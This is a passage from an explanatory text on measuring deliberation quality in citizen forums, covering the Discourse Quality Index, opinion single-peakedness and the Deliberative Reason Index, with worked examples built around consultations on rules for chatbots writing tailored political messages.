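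At Europolis, only 10% of speeches reached the same level of justification, but 4% were disrespectful, compared with 24% in the parliamentary debates. *Discourse Quality in Deliberative Citizen Forums* (Himmelroos, 2017) compared Europolis with forums in Finland, Belgium and Kansas, and found high respect and moderate justification in all of them. The comparison gives an organiser some idea of what to expect, but not a pass mark. Bächtiger and Lindell quote the political theorist John Dryzek's complaint that the index "is just a comparative measure".

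If the scores track good reasoning, well-justified arguments should also persuade people more than poorly justified ones. Gerber tested this on two questions. When participants discussed whether to give irregular immigrants legal status, they moved towards the side with the better-justified arguments. When they discussed whether the EU or its member states should control immigration, they moved towards the side mentioned most often, and the level of justification made no clear difference. Later research on American college discussions also found that justified statements were associated with larger shifts of opinion.

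Gerber compared people in the top and bottom tenths for deliberation quality. The top group changed its opinions slightly less on both questions, but with fewer than 20 people in each group, neither difference was statistically significant. The comparison therefore doesn't establish whether skilled deliberators are more open to changing their minds or less likely to follow the crowd.

The evidence for other text measures is no stronger. *Textual indicators of deliberative dialogue* reviews 67 studies of public online discussions and identifies 123 measures, most of which rely on human coders. The reviewers rated the measures' reliability as medium to low overall, partly because they gave a hand-coded measure a low rating if the researchers who used it had published no figure for agreement between coders. The published figures averaged 0.78.

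Criterion validity was low. Few studies had checked whether a measure predicted anything outside the text, such as readers' ratings of the discussion. Researchers more often tried to explain why some discussions were more civil than others, and assumed that civility was a sign of quality. The reviewers point out that people sometimes use incivility to resist oppression or to show familiarity.

The review found high construct validity for measures of civility and rationality. Eleven people read the definition of each measure and sorted it into one of six dimensions of deliberation or an "other" category. Of the 77 measures they placed clearly in one dimension, 74 concerned civility or rationality and three concerned equality. This shows that the definitions match the concepts, but a coder could still apply a well-matched definition of rationality to the first speaker's empty speech and give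 it full marks.

### The Geneva experiment

In *Small Differences that Matter* (2014), Baccaro, Bächtiger and Deville compared the quality of discussions with their effects. In March 2012, 122 students in Geneva discussed whether foreigners who had lived there legally for at least eight years should be able to vote and stand for office. The students got no briefing and heard no experts, which makes it easier to attribute the results to the discussion.

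The researchers randomly assigned the students to three formats, with four groups in each. In the first, the moderator asked everyone to begin by taking a position and justifying it. In the second, people only introduced themselves and were told not to take a position yet. In the third, they discussed relevant values and facts for about 40 minutes before taking positions. Each discussion lasted about 75 minutes, and coders scored 1,361 contributions.

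| | Position first | No position at the start | Reflection first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions offering a relevant consideration | 91% | 81% | 81% |
| Empty contributions | 7% | 16% | 15% |
| Average opinion change in either direction, on a 0–10 scale | 1.03 | 1.83 | 1.20 |
| Gain in knowledge score | 0.071 | 0.024 | 0.080 |
| Influence of the group's starting opinion | 0.17 | 1.14 | 0.49 |

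The last row shows how much further a person's opinion moved towards support for each extra point of initial support among the other group members. Only the 1.14 figure is statistically significant. Students who began without positions changed their minds most, but they also followed their group most closely, and their gain in knowledge was too small to distinguish from zero.

Participants in the format with the weakest discussion became less favourable to foreigners' rights by 1.4 points on average, although they argued explicitly against extending those rights in only about 1% of their contributions. The arguments they heard are unlikely to explain such a large shift. An organiser who judged success by opinion change would have chosen this format.

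The experiment is a less convincing test of the coding. The reflection-first groups made about as many empty contributions as the groups that began without positions, and offered relevant considerations no more often, yet their measured gain in knowledge was the largest of the three formats. They justified a larger share of their positions (92% against 76%), but this difference was not statistically significant. The gains in knowledge are also so uncertain that the differences between formats could easily be due to chance. With four groups per format, one unusual group could have a large effect.

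Baccaro and colleagues conclude that there may be a trade-off between changing opinions and discussing them well. The experiment is worth repeating with more groups and with people who have less practice than university students at defending a position in public.

### Repairing the index

In a chapter of *Research Methods in Deliberative Democracy*, Bächtiger, Gerber and Fournier-Tombs (2022) list several blind spots in the index that two of them helped develop, including the substance of arguments. Steenbergen and colleagues had suggested that coders take notes on substance, tone of voice and anything else the scores leave out. These notes help researchers interpret a debate but don't change its score. An evaluator could also check participants' factual claims, as researchers did for the Oregon panels.

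A transcript also doesn't show whether speakers are sincere. The first speaker on the invented panel might own a company that sells tailored messages, and nothing in the transcript would show it. Gerber argues that insincerity is less of a problem in a Deliberative Poll because participants make no binding decisions and so have less to gain from pretending. That argument would be weaker if an AI company promised to adopt whatever rule the panel wrote.

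The index also takes too little account of a discussion's setting and purpose. Bächtiger and Lindell argue that a public debate in parliament mainly lets politicians set out their reasons, while listening and respect should be more common behind closed doors. On a panel about chatbots, the opening session might be meant to collect experiences, and the final one to settle the wording of a rule. Scoring both for compromise would underrate the opening session.

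Bächtiger and colleagues propose measures that fit the context and can recognise deliberation spread across several people or places. For example, one person might tell the story about her mother, another might notice that nobody could have corrected the lie, and a third might suggest publishing the messages. Scored separately, each speech could get a modest score even though the three together make a good argument. Coders would need to follow an idea from one speaker to the next, which is harder than scoring speeches one by one and could make them agree less often.

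It is also unclear how to combine the scores. Steenbergen and colleagues made an index by adding the scores for justification and respect for groups, plus a point for mentioning the common good. The first invented speaker would get 5 out of 6 and the second 2. The researchers left out respect for demands because, in the few speeches where they could compare all the scores, it fell as the others rose. Steiner and colleagues likewise found that speakers who made sophisticated arguments did not always respect their opponents, and they often had to analyse the scores separately.

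Adding scores lets a speaker make up for contempt with elaborate reasons. To avoid this, Bächtiger and colleagues suggest a lexical scale, which Scudder also uses for listening. An evaluator might, for instance, give no credit for justification until a speaker has acknowledged someone else's argument. But somebody has to choose the order, which affects who does well. The second speaker would end up at the bottom of the scale if acknowledging others came first, but would easily beat the first speaker if new information did.

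### Consultations that leave nothing to code

All these schemes need a record of people talking to one another, and several of the consultations on AI behaviour produced no such record. Participants in Anthropic's and OpenAI's exercises never replied to one another. Coders could check whether participants' written statements and explanations gave reasons, but could not fairly score respect for counterarguments.

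Scoring would only partly work for the Habermas Machine. Coders could check whether users' written criticisms take account of other people's views. But a language model writes the group statement, so a high score for the statement would reflect the model's reasoning rather than the users'.

Meta's and Stanford's forums are better suited to coding because participants talked by video in small groups. The organisers would still have to make usable recordings and pay for the coding. In the Finnish forum on nuclear power that Himmelroos studied, poor sound and technical faults left only eight of the twelve groups with transcripts good enough to code. Falk and Lapesa (2022), in *Scaling up Discourse Quality Annotation for Political Science*, say that expert coding is slow and usually yields small datasets, which is why researchers have turned to automated scoring.

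## How can the pattern of a group's opinions reveal reasoning?

Coders score what people say, but a group may come to share an understanding that nobody states in full. *Intersubjective reasoning in political deliberation* (2019) describes this understanding as a network of "if-then" links, some of them unspoken, between considerations and preferences. If these links exist, they should affect the answers people give in private, so researchers use opinion-structuration measures to look for them in survey data.

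Suppose two members of a panel agree about nearly every consideration that bears on tailored political messages. Both think that voters should make up their own minds, that lies in private messages go uncorrected, and that warning labels don't help. If one wants a ban and the other wants no limits, at least one of them may not have connected what they believe with what they want. These measures rest on the idea that people who share an understanding of an issue should disagree about the options in proportion to their disagreement about the considerations.

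### Consensus and meta-consensus

In *The Ends of Deliberation* (2007), Niemeyer and Dryzek argue that good deliberation should produce meta-consensus, which is agreement on which considerations matter and how they bear on the options, even where people choose differently. They distinguish between values, beliefs and preferences, and the table applies this distinction to tailored messages.

| | Consensus | Meta-consensus |
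|---|---|---|
| Values | Everyone puts the voter's independence first | Everyone accepts that the voter's independence and the sender's freedom both matter |
| Beliefs | Everyone thinks that tailored messages sway voters | Everyone accepts that the claim is credible and relevant, though some doubt it |
| Preferences | Everyone wants a ban | Everyone agrees on which rules are worth considering, or on what the choice between them is about |

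A group can also have consensus without meta-consensus. Niemeyer and Dryzek studied a jury of 12 Australians who spent four days in 2000 discussing the Bloomfield Track, a rough road through the Daintree rainforest in Queensland. They identified several viewpoints among the jurors. One was that road-building was progress and would benefit everybody. Another was that soil from the road was damaging the coral reef below, and that a better surface might reduce the damage. Each gave a quite different reason to upgrade the road.

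Agreement of this kind can disappear when people stop believing one of the reasons for it. The jurors' average score for the claim about the reef fell from 1.40 to −0.80 over the four days, on a scale from −4 to 4. By the end, none of them ranked upgrading the road to gravel higher than third out of five options.

Meta-consensus is hard to observe directly. A survey can show that someone disagrees with a claim, but not whether she thinks others could reasonably believe it. Niemeyer and Dryzek relied mainly on the jury's discussions and interviews afterwards to judge which claims the jurors accepted as credible. The measures below use people's rankings and ratings, which are easier to collect, to detect signs of meta-consensus.

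### A vote that goes round in a circle

The simplest of these measures uses only rankings of the options. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a political message aimed at one voter. The chatbot could refuse, write the message with a warning to the recipient that an AI tailored it, or write it without a warning. Three people rank these options.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
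| Nadia | Refuse | Comply with a warning | Comply |
| Tom | Comply with a warning | Comply | Refuse |
| Ruth | Comply | Refuse | Comply with a warning |

Nadia and Ruth would rather the AI refuse a request than comply with a warning. Nadia and Tom would rather it comply with a warning than without one. Tom and Ruth would rather it comply without a warning than refuse. Each option therefore loses to another by two votes to one, even though each person's ranking is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this problem in the eighteenth century.

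A company that decided by a series of votes could choose the winner by choosing the order of the votes. If the first vote were between refusing and complying with a warning, refusing would win but then lose to complying without a warning. If the first vote were between complying with and without a warning, complying with a warning would win but then lose to refusing.

Such cycles can't occur if an odd number of people have single-peaked rankings. Rankings are single-peaked if the options can be arranged from left to right, in the same order for everybody, so that each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite on either side. If people are then lined up by where their favourites fall in that order, the middle person's favourite beats every other option in a majority vote.

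The natural arrangement of the options is refusing, complying with a warning, and complying without one. Nadia's and Tom's rankings fit it, but Ruth's doesn't, because she prefers both ends to the middle. No arrangement can fit more than two of the three rankings, because a ranking of three options fits unless it puts the middle option last, and each option here is ranked last by someone. The group's proximity to single-peakedness is therefore 2/3.

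That sounds respectable, but it is the worst possible score for three options if nobody ranks any of them equally. Some option must come last for no more than a third of the people, and putting it in the middle makes everyone else's ranking fit. For *k* options, the lowest possible score is:

2^(k−1) / k!

This gives 1/3 for four options and 2/15 for five, so a score for three options isn't directly comparable with a score for five.

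Ruth may also have a good reason for her ranking. She might think that a warning would make honest messages look like tricks, so it would be better to send a message without one or to send nothing. Nadia and Tom may be thinking about how much freedom the sender should have, while Ruth is thinking about whether voters will trust what they read. A group that discussed both questions would have considered more of the issue than a group that discussed only one, and might score lower as a result.

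### What happened in nine Deliberative Polls

In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013), List, Luskin and colleagues tested whether deliberation makes groups more single-peaked. They used rankings from nine Deliberative Polls on 13 issues, including electricity supply in Texas and the future of the British monarchy. For each issue, they found the arrangement of options that fitted the largest share of participants before the event, did the same afterwards, and compared the two shares.

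| Public attention to the issue before the event | Issues | Average share that fitted before | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | 0.486 | +0.141 |
| Moderate | 3 | 0.308 | +0.116 |
| High | 3 | 0.751 | −0.006 |

The researchers had expected smaller gains on well-known issues, because people had already been able to discuss them. The biggest gain was on whether the towns around New Haven, Connecticut, should share their property-tax revenue. Few people had thought about this question before, and the options ran naturally from full local control to compulsory sharing. On this issue, the share of rankings that fitted one arrangement rose from 0.515 to 0.803.

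People's first choices did not generally become more alike. List and colleagues measured agreement on first choices by squaring each option's share and adding the results, which gives 1 if everyone has the same favourite. This figure fell on nine of the 13 issues. In a poll for the Texas electricity company SWEPCO, 69% of participants with a first choice initially favoured new wind or solar plants. Afterwards, 51% favoured conservation and 29% wind or solar. Agreement fell from 0.519 to 0.369, while proximity to single-peakedness rose from 0.405 to 0.556.

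But the rise in that poll may have happened because the weekend helped more people form a first choice, without making their preferences any more orderly. List and colleagues calculated the shares out of all participants, and a person needs a first choice to count as single-peaked. Only 149 of the 232 participants had one before the event, compared with 224 afterwards. The number of people with single-peaked rankings rose from 94 to 129, but as a share of those with a first choice, it fell from 63% to 58%. The same calculation for tax sharing in New Haven gives a rise from 57% to 82%, so the improvement there went well beyond more people forming a first choice.

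New Haven also provides the best evidence that discussion caused the change. Half the participants discussed tax sharing before the local airport, and the other half did the reverse. In each half, most or all of the rise on tax sharing came while that half was discussing it. If the briefing materials participants read at home had caused the rise, it should have come earlier.

A group's rankings could become more single-peaked without its members thinking much. If politicians' rankings already follow a left-to-right pattern, anyone who copies a favourite politician will fit it too. To check for this, List and colleagues divided participants by their scores on a knowledge test taken after the event. On the ten issues with enough test questions, proximity to single-peakedness rose by an average of 0.147 among the more knowledgeable half and 0.052 among the rest. This counts against mere copying,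 although people who follow politics closely may be good both at knowledge tests and at spotting what their side thinks.

A bigger weakness is that rankings don't include reasons. In the Bloomfield Track jury, nine of the 12 jurors' rankings initially fitted an arrangement of the options by how much access the road would allow, and ten did after four days. An evaluator who had only these figures would conclude that little had happened, and would miss that belief in the damage to the reef had collapsed.

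### Disagreeing in proportion

The Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) compares people's preferences with the considerations behind them. *How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2023) bases it on the idea that members of a deliberating group build a common framework for thinking about an issue. The framework should be coherent, so that people can see how each other's conclusions follow from their beliefs and values. People should also integrate all the relevant considerations, not just the ones that suit them.

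Niemeyer and colleagues illustrate coherence with an environmentalist who surprises her group by supporting nuclear power. The others had assumed environmentalists opposed it because of its risks. She explains that she now thinks climate change is the greater danger. The others needn't agree with her, but they can now see why she differs, and anyone who weighs the two risks as she does should lean the same way.

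If everyone reasons within such a framework, the more two people disagree about the considerations, the more they should disagree about what to do. An evaluator can check this without deciding which considerations are true or which option is best.

However, the assumption that disagreements should be proportional is open to challenge. Two people might agree on 29 out of 30 considerations and differ only on whether it is always wrong to exploit a private person's fears. If that one settles the matter for them, they could reasonably want opposite rules. The index would rate them as inconsistent because it weights every consideration equally. Niemeyer and colleagues could reply that someone who lets one consideration override 29 others hasn't integrated them. But many people believe that some things are wrong whatever the benefits, and a measure of reasoning shouldn't rest on the assumption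 that they are mistaken.

### The survey behind the index

Participants privately complete the same survey before and after the discussion. In one part, they say how far they agree with around 20 to 40 statements about the issue. In the other, they rank a small set of options, usually fewer than ten.

Researchers took the 42 statements in the Bloomfield Track survey from interviews, media coverage and parliamentary reports. The statements included claims of fact, such as that the road gave quick access to remote areas, and broad principles, such as "No development should be permitted in World Heritage areas such as the Daintree." Another was "The fate of the Bloomfield Track is of no concern to me." The five options ranged from an asphalt road to closing the track and restoring the land.

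The jurors sorted the statements along a nine-point scale with a fixed number of places at each point, so they had to decide which statements mattered most to them. This technique is part of Q methodology, which psychologists developed to compare people's whole outlooks on a subject. In other studies, participants rate each statement separately on an agreement scale, which is quicker but lets them agree strongly with everything.

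Some of the Bloomfield statements come close to repeating an option. One was that there was probably little point in closing the track now that it existed. Anyone who agrees will probably rank closure low, and that consistency takes no reasoning. The more such statements a survey contains, the easier it is for a group to get a high score.

### From answers to a score

The calculation takes each possible pair of participants in turn. A group of *n* people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the 12 Bloomfield jurors made 66. For each pair, the evaluator works out two correlations:

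- *c* compares the two people's ratings of the statements.
- *p* compares their rankings of the options.

Flechtner (2025), in *Automatic generation of DRI Statements*, specifies Spearman's rank correlation, which uses only the order of people's answers. Someone who mildly agrees with most statements can therefore correlate perfectly with someone who mildly disagrees with most of them. A correlation of 1 means that two people put everything in the same order, −1 means that they put everything in opposite orders, and 0 means that their orders have no overall relation. The evaluator can't calculate a correlation for someone who gives every statement the same rating, because her answers have no order.

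The evaluator then plots each pair as a point, with *c* on the horizontal axis and *p* on the vertical one. If a pair agrees about the options exactly as much as about the considerations, its point falls on the diagonal line where *c* and *p* are equal. Other points are some distance away, measured at right angles to the line:

d = |c − p| / √2

Each participant gets an individual score based on the average distance for all the pairs that include them, and the group's score is the average of the individual scores. The original scaling sets the score at 1 when the average distance is zero, and takes away more as the distance grows:

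DRI = 1 − 2√2 × (mean d)

*The Deliberative Deficit* uses a simpler formula that skips the geometry and gives the same result:

DRI = 1 − 2 × (mean of |c − p|)

Here is an invented group of three people, A, B and C.

| Pair | Considerations (c) | Preferences (p) | Difference | Distance (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.141 |
| A and C | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.4 | 0.283 |
| B and C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
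| Average | | | 0.2 | 0.141 |

The simpler formula gives 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6. The original scaling gives 1 − 2.83 × 0.141, which is also 0.6.

A and B agree most, but B and C are the most consistent pair, because they agree slightly about both the considerations and the options. The individual scores are 0.4 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.6 for C. A's score also depends on the others' answers, so a low score doesn't show that A reasons badly. A might be the only one who has noticed how a consideration affects the choice.

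Niemeyer and Dryzek used an earlier version of the measure, based on how closely the points followed a sloping line of best fit. In the Bloomfield Track jury, the correlation between *c* and *p* rose from −0.12 to 0.75. That version worked poorly for groups who agreed about almost everything. Their points bunched in one corner of the graph, where no line fits well, and a group with complete agreement could score very low. Measuring the distance from the diagonal avoids this problem.

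It also creates a new problem, because conformity on both parts of the survey can raise the score. If everybody gives identical answers, both correlations are 1 for every pair, the differences are all zero, and the group scores a perfect 1, whether its members reasoned their way there or copied their answers from the same leaflet. The developers have tried to answer this objection.

### How low can the score go?

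The index can range from −3 to 1, although *The Deliberative Deficit* gives its range as −1 to 1. Each correlation can be anywhere from −1 to 1, so the two can differ by as much as 2. If two people rate the statements identically but rank the options in opposite orders, *c* is 1 and *p* is −1, and the formula gives 1 − 2 × 2 = −3.

Larger groups can't reach −3, because three people can't all rank the options in the reverse of one another's order. But a small group can fall below −1. Suppose four people rate the statements identically but split into two camps of two that rank the options in opposite orders. Four of their six pairs have a difference of 2 and the other two have no difference, so the average is 1.33 and the score is −1.67. With two camps of a hundred, the score would be very close to −1. Real groups rarely score near any of these values, and Niemeyer and colleagues describe the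 working range as 0 to 1 in most cases.

### How much of the score is chance?

A ranking of five options contains very little information. If two people rank *k* options at random, the correlation between their rankings averages zero, with a standard deviation of:

1 / √(k − 1)

When two people rank five options at random, the correlation between their rankings has a standard deviation of 0.5, which is large on a scale from −1 to 1. More than a fifth of such pairs would have a correlation of 0.5 or higher. If two people have identical rankings and one of them swaps her first and last choices, the correlation falls from 1 to −0.6. Correlations between ratings vary much less by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.19 for 30 statements.

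Noise of this kind doesn't simply cancel out in a large group, because the index ignores the direction of each difference, so it affects the score a group would get by chance. If every pair had a *c* of exactly 0 and everyone ranked five options at random, the average difference would be 0.42 and the expected score 0.16. With nine options, the correlations between random rankings would tend to be closer to zero and the expected score would be about 0.42, so a company could get a better score just by offering more options.

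The chance score also depends on how much people agree about the considerations. Before the Bloomfield jury met, the jurors' ratings had an average correlation of 0.45. If every pair had a *c* of 0.45 and ranked the five options at random, the expected score would be about −0.11, close to the −0.07 that Niemeyer and colleagues report for the jury at that stage. They accept that scores are strictly comparable only when groups use the same survey. Even then, two groups will have different chance scores if one agrees more about the considerations than the other.

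A permutation test estimates the group's chance score. The evaluator leaves each person's ratings as they are, shuffles the rankings among the participants, and recalculates the index. If the real score depends on a link between what each person thinks and what they want, shuffling should usually lower the score. The software package described in *deliberr* (Kreia Umbelino and Veri, 2026) runs 10,000 permutations by default and reports a *p*-value, the share of permutations that score at least as high as the real data.

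The test is especially useful for groups that mostly agree. If everyone gives identical answers, shuffling changes nothing, so every permutation scores 1, just like the real data. The *p*-value is therefore 1, and the perfect score is no evidence of a link between considerations and preferences. A score of 0.5 with a *p*-value of 0.001 would be much better evidence of one.

The test is of little use for very small groups. The rankings in the worked example can be shared out among the three people in only six ways, including the real one, so the *p*-value can't fall much below one in six, however well their answers fit together. A dozen people have about 479 million possible arrangements, which is more than enough for the test.

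An ordinary significance test would be misleading here because it treats the 66 pairs of jurors in a jury of 12 as independent pieces of evidence. Each juror belongs to 11 pairs, so one careless ranking affects 11 points on the graph. Shuffling whole rankings accounts for this overlap because it keeps each ranking's effect on all 11 pairs together.

A low *p*-value shows that considerations and preferences are linked at the time of the survey, but not that discussion created the link, since people can arrive with well-organised opinions. Kreia Umbelino and Veri's software offers an original and an adjusted version of the index, and uses the adjusted one by default. An evaluator should report the version used, the number of options and the *p*-value alongside the score.

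### Writing the survey for one clause

A company that wanted to use the index would need a separate survey for each question it put to the public. It couldn't sensibly ask about a whole model specification, because the considerations that bear on political messages have little to do with those that bear on medical advice. For a clause on political messages tailored to one voter, the options might be:

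1. Refuse, and offer to write a message for a general audience.
2. Write the message only if it appeals to the voter's known interests and avoids private fears.
3. Write the message with a notice that an AI has tailored it.
4. Write the message only if the sender agrees to publish it.
5. Write the message without any special limits.

Participants would also rate 20 to 40 statements. The eight below show the mix of values, beliefs and personal attitudes the survey would need.

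| Kind of consideration | Statement |
|---|---|
| Value | A campaign with little money should have access to the same tools as a rich one. |
| Value | Protecting people from manipulation matters more than helping campaigns reach them. |
| Belief | Tailored messages are hardly more persuasive than ordinary ones. |
| Belief | When only one person sees a false message, nobody is likely to correct it. |
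| Belief | Most people ignore notices about how a message was written. |
| Experience | I have received political messages that seemed designed to frighten me. |
| Trust | AI companies would notice if somebody used a chatbot to send thousands of such messages. |
| Indifference | It makes no difference to me how campaigns write their messages. |

None of these statements names a rule. A participant has to work out what a belief about notices implies for the third option, and two people who share that belief may find they have drawn different conclusions from it. "Chatbots should never target individual voters" would be a poor statement for this survey because it restates the first option.

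The choice of statements can change the score even if nobody's thinking changes. Suppose the company added ten statements that almost everyone accepts, such as "Elections should be fair." People's ratings would look more alike, while their rankings stayed the same. A pair that was perfectly consistent at (0.2, 0.2) might move to (0.5, 0.2), and its score would drop from 1 to 0.4. In *Deliberative Reason Index* (2022), Niemeyer and Veri acknowledge that the method is sensitive to the survey and recommend a series of pilot tests to check that the survey covers the relevant considerations and options.

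Flechtner explains that if the survey leaves out something that affects people's choices, their rankings can change with no matching change in their ratings. Suppose the story of the mother who got a false message turns several panel members against tailored messages. Without a statement about uncorrected lies, the survey would record their new preferences but not the consideration behind them, and the group's score could fall because its members had learned something.

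To avoid gaps, researchers usually interview people and read widely before writing the statements, which takes a lot of work. Flechtner tried to reduce this work for a Swiss citizens' assembly on health costs by having a language model draft statements from a large collection of news articles. This could cover far more public debate than a few interviews, but it would tend to miss considerations that journalists don't write about. For the political-messages survey, it would be worth interviewing some people who have received such messages and some who have written them before fixing the list. Adding a statement after participants have completed the first survey would prevent a fair comparison of their scores before and after the discussion.

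## Does a rising Deliberative Reason Index prove that people reasoned together?

The Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) rose in 16 of the 19 forums where its developers have applied it. They conclude that ordinary people can reason well together about politics under the right conditions. But a score can rise for other reasons, so a rise alone would not prove that a company's own panel reasoned well together.

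### Nineteen forums

Niemeyer and colleagues used all 19 forums for which they had suitable data. Seventeen were mini-publics, and the other two brought together stakeholders, people with a direct interest in the issue. The analysis includes 387 of the 722 people who deliberated.

Each topic needed its own survey, so the researchers adjusted for different starting levels and compared changes in scores. Taking part raised a person's score by an average of 0.113 on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1. Age, gender and education made little difference.

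The researchers also looked for features of the forums that might explain why some improved more than others. The most important was group building, meaning activities at the start that prepare people to work together. They graded it on five levels. At level 3, the most common, organisers give participants rules for the discussion. At level 4, participants write the rules themselves, and at level 5 they also get mindfulness training to make them more aware of their own reasoning. Each extra level was associated with a score about 0.076 higher. Longer forums did no better than shorter ones.

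Complexity made it harder for the index to rise, except in forums with the most group building. The researchers rated complexity from 1 to 4 according to how broad the task was, how technical the issue was, and whether the issue was local or international. A rule for a chatbot used worldwide would probably get a high rating.

On complex issues, forums also did worse when participants expected to influence policy directly, perhaps because they started campaigning for their favourite option. The difference was statistically significant only between the lowest and highest levels of expected influence. Still, a company's promise to adopt whatever its panel decides may not improve the panel's reasoning.

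These findings about design are less certain than the average rise because they rest on only 19 forums, only one of which reached level 5. Veri and Niemeyer (2025), in *Deliberative reason and the effect of minipublic configurations*, add that no forum combined group building with a voting procedure. Some of the apparent benefit of group building may therefore come from the absence of a vote, since voting can push people to pick a side and defend it.

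### Queensland and Uppsala

The Queensland jury on the Bloomfield Track had one of the lowest starting scores, but its score rose from −0.07 to 0.49 in four days, about five times the average rise. Before they met, the jurors agreed on many of the considerations, but this agreement had little connection with how they ranked the options. Niemeyer and colleagues blame the public campaigns over the road, in which environmentalists and developers both made misleading claims. By the end, the jurors' agreement about the road reflected their agreement about the considerations.

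This is a large rise, but in a jury of 12 each person can change the score a lot. Suppose one juror ranked the options carelessly the first time and carefully the second, which reduced the mismatch in each of her 11 pairs by 0.6. The group's score would rise by 0.2 even if nobody else had changed an answer.

The Uppsala study in Sweden compared two groups that deliberated with a control group that only filled in the surveys at the same times. One deliberating group got a briefing on how to conduct the discussion. The other did more group building and had mindfulness training. All three groups started with similarly high scores. Both deliberating groups improved substantially, the second more than the first, while the control group did not.

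The control group helps rule out the possibility that people become more consistent just by taking the same survey twice. They might remember the statements and think about them in between, but in Uppsala this wasn't enough to raise the score. The evidence is limited, since Niemeyer and colleagues had only 39 control participants with complete surveys. The comparison also can't separate the effects of mindfulness, group building and a particularly good facilitator.

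### People who leave

At one forum on climate change, the strongest sceptics walked out when they realised that their views would not prevail, and the group's score improved after they left.

A score can rise this way even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose two members of a group of ten reason very differently from the rest. The average difference between agreement on considerations and agreement on preferences is 0.6 for pairs that include either of them, and 0.25 for all other pairs. The group's score is 0.24. If the two leave and everyone else gives the same answers again, the score rises to 0.50.

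Researchers can avoid this problem by calculating both scores from the same people, as Niemeyer and colleagues' main analysis does with two observations per person. But that analysis covers only the people who stayed and answered, which leaves out 335 of the 722 deliberators, or 46%. If those 335 people were more confused than the others, or more at odds with their groups, the true average rise was smaller than 0.113.

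The researchers did test for a different bias, in which small forums report suspiciously large effects, and found no sign of it. That test compares forums, so it can't show whether the people who answered in each forum were typical of all its participants.

### Going along with the group

Participants might also give in to the majority. Niemeyer and colleagues reply that this should lower the score, because people who give in on the options may not change their views on the considerations.

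The formula partly supports them. Suppose all the Queensland jurors had come to rank the options identically, but the correlation between each pair's views on the considerations had stayed at the jury's initial average of 0.45. Their score would have been 1 − 2 × 0.55, or −0.10, slightly below their starting score. If that correlation had also risen to 0.9, the score would have been 0.80. The index can therefore detect when people only go along with a decision, but not when they also adopt the whole outlook behind it.

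Niemeyer and colleagues have two replies to the second possibility. Participants complete the surveys in private, so they have nothing to gain socially by pretending to agree. And in plots such as those from Uppsala, pairs who still disagreed about both the considerations and the options also moved closer to the diagonal. If everybody had converged on one outlook, there would be no such pairs.

By the end of the Queensland jury, pairs of jurors who agreed more about the considerations also tended to agree more about the options. This offers some further support, because conformity to a single view would not obviously produce that pattern.

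The index could rise without people reasoning together if members conformed to one of two views. Suppose a panel hears two advocates, one for banning tailored political messages and one for allowing them, and half the members adopt everything each advocate says. Any two members will then agree about both the considerations and the options, or disagree about both, depending on whether they followed the same advocate. Every pair could fall close to the diagonal, and the group would get a very high score. Shuffling the rankings between members would lower that score, so the group would pass a permutation test too.

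Private surveys wouldn't reveal this either, because everyone would give their sincere opinion. An evaluator would have to look at the discussion itself, for example to see whether members of each camp answered the other side's arguments or only repeated their own advocate's.

### What the briefing contributes

Niemeyer and colleagues accept that information alone can raise the score somewhat. They say its effect is hard to isolate when people also deliberate, and that deliberation has at least as strong an effect. Even so, information could account for a large part of the rise. The Uppsala control group can't be used to separate the two effects, because its members took the surveys without joining a forum.

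In an abstract for a talk, Niemeyer says that results from the index challenge widely held assumptions, including "the primacy of deliberative exchange". Preparation, learning and private reflection may therefore matter more than the discussion. A person who reads a good briefing and works out what follows from it has reasoned well, and a company may be satisfied with that, but it would be wrong to credit the group discussion for that reasoning.

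Experts could also raise the score by giving everyone the same way of looking at an issue. Niemeyer and colleagues think this is unlikely in a diverse group that hears advocates from several sides, and they report no sign of it. They also say there is nothing wrong with accepting an expert's framework after thinking it over.

This argument depends on the forum having balanced information and speakers who really disagree. A company that makes chatbots would have to show that its consultation met those conditions. Even experts who disagree about whether a chatbot should write tailored messages might both assume that the company can detect anyone who abuses the service.

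### When everyone is wrong

Suppose that assumption is false. The company tells participants in its briefing that its systems catch almost everybody who sends thousands of misleading messages, but they actually catch very few. Participants believe the briefing to different degrees. Those who trust it most prefer a permissive rule, those who trust it least prefer a ban, and the rest choose something in between. Their disagreements about the options match their disagreements about the considerations, so the group scores well. The same answers would have produced the same score if the briefing had been accurate.

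The replies about private surveys and scatterplots don't help in this case, because participants have no reason to hide their views and the pairs who disagree fall close to the diagonal. Both kinds of evidence can show that people connected their beliefs with their preferences, but not that the beliefs were true.

The index is designed not to measure the content of people's views. Niemeyer and colleagues expect that a group that takes all the relevant considerations into account will tend to reject indefensible ideas, such as conspiracy theories, because its members check whether claims fit together. This may work if someone in the group has a reason to doubt the claim. A member who knows how easily people evade spam filters might question the company's figures, but a panel without such a member could accept them.

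The same limitation applies to the Queensland jury. Over the four days, jurors went from believing that soil from the road was damaging the reef to doubting it. They may have been right to change their minds, but the rise in the index is not evidence that they were. To find out, an evaluator would have to ask a marine scientist.

### Scores from random answers

A group can also score fairly well on the index even if its members have no clear views, because random answers tend to produce two correlations near zero, which count as consistent.

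Veri (2026) tested the problem with simulated surveys in *Correcting Low-Signal Sensitivity in the Deliberative Reason Index*. When every answer was random, groups of 30 scored 0.394 on average and groups of 100 scored 0.677. The simulations compared two halves of each group instead of pairs of people, so these figures don't apply directly to the 19 forums. When researchers compare pairs, a larger group doesn't get a higher score by chance, but random answers to a survey like the one in Queensland would still score somewhere between 0.1 and 0.2. If the jurors had lost interest and filled in the second survey at random, their score would have risen by about 0.2. Their score reached 0.49, so random answering can't plausibly explain most of the rise, though it could explain a smaller one elsewhere.

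Veri adjusts the index to give less credit to a pair when both of their correlations are below 0.2. Completely random answers then score 0.132 in groups of 30 and −0.094 in groups of 100. However, the formula printed in the paper can't produce this improvement, because it multiplies the distance for weak pairs by a number below one, which moves them closer to the diagonal and raises the score. Anyone who programs the adjustment should check that it lowers the score for random data.

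Veri also recalculated the scores for five Swiss forums.

| Forum | People | Original index | Adjusted index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bellinzona | 8 | 0.45 → 0.64 | 0.45 → 0.64 |
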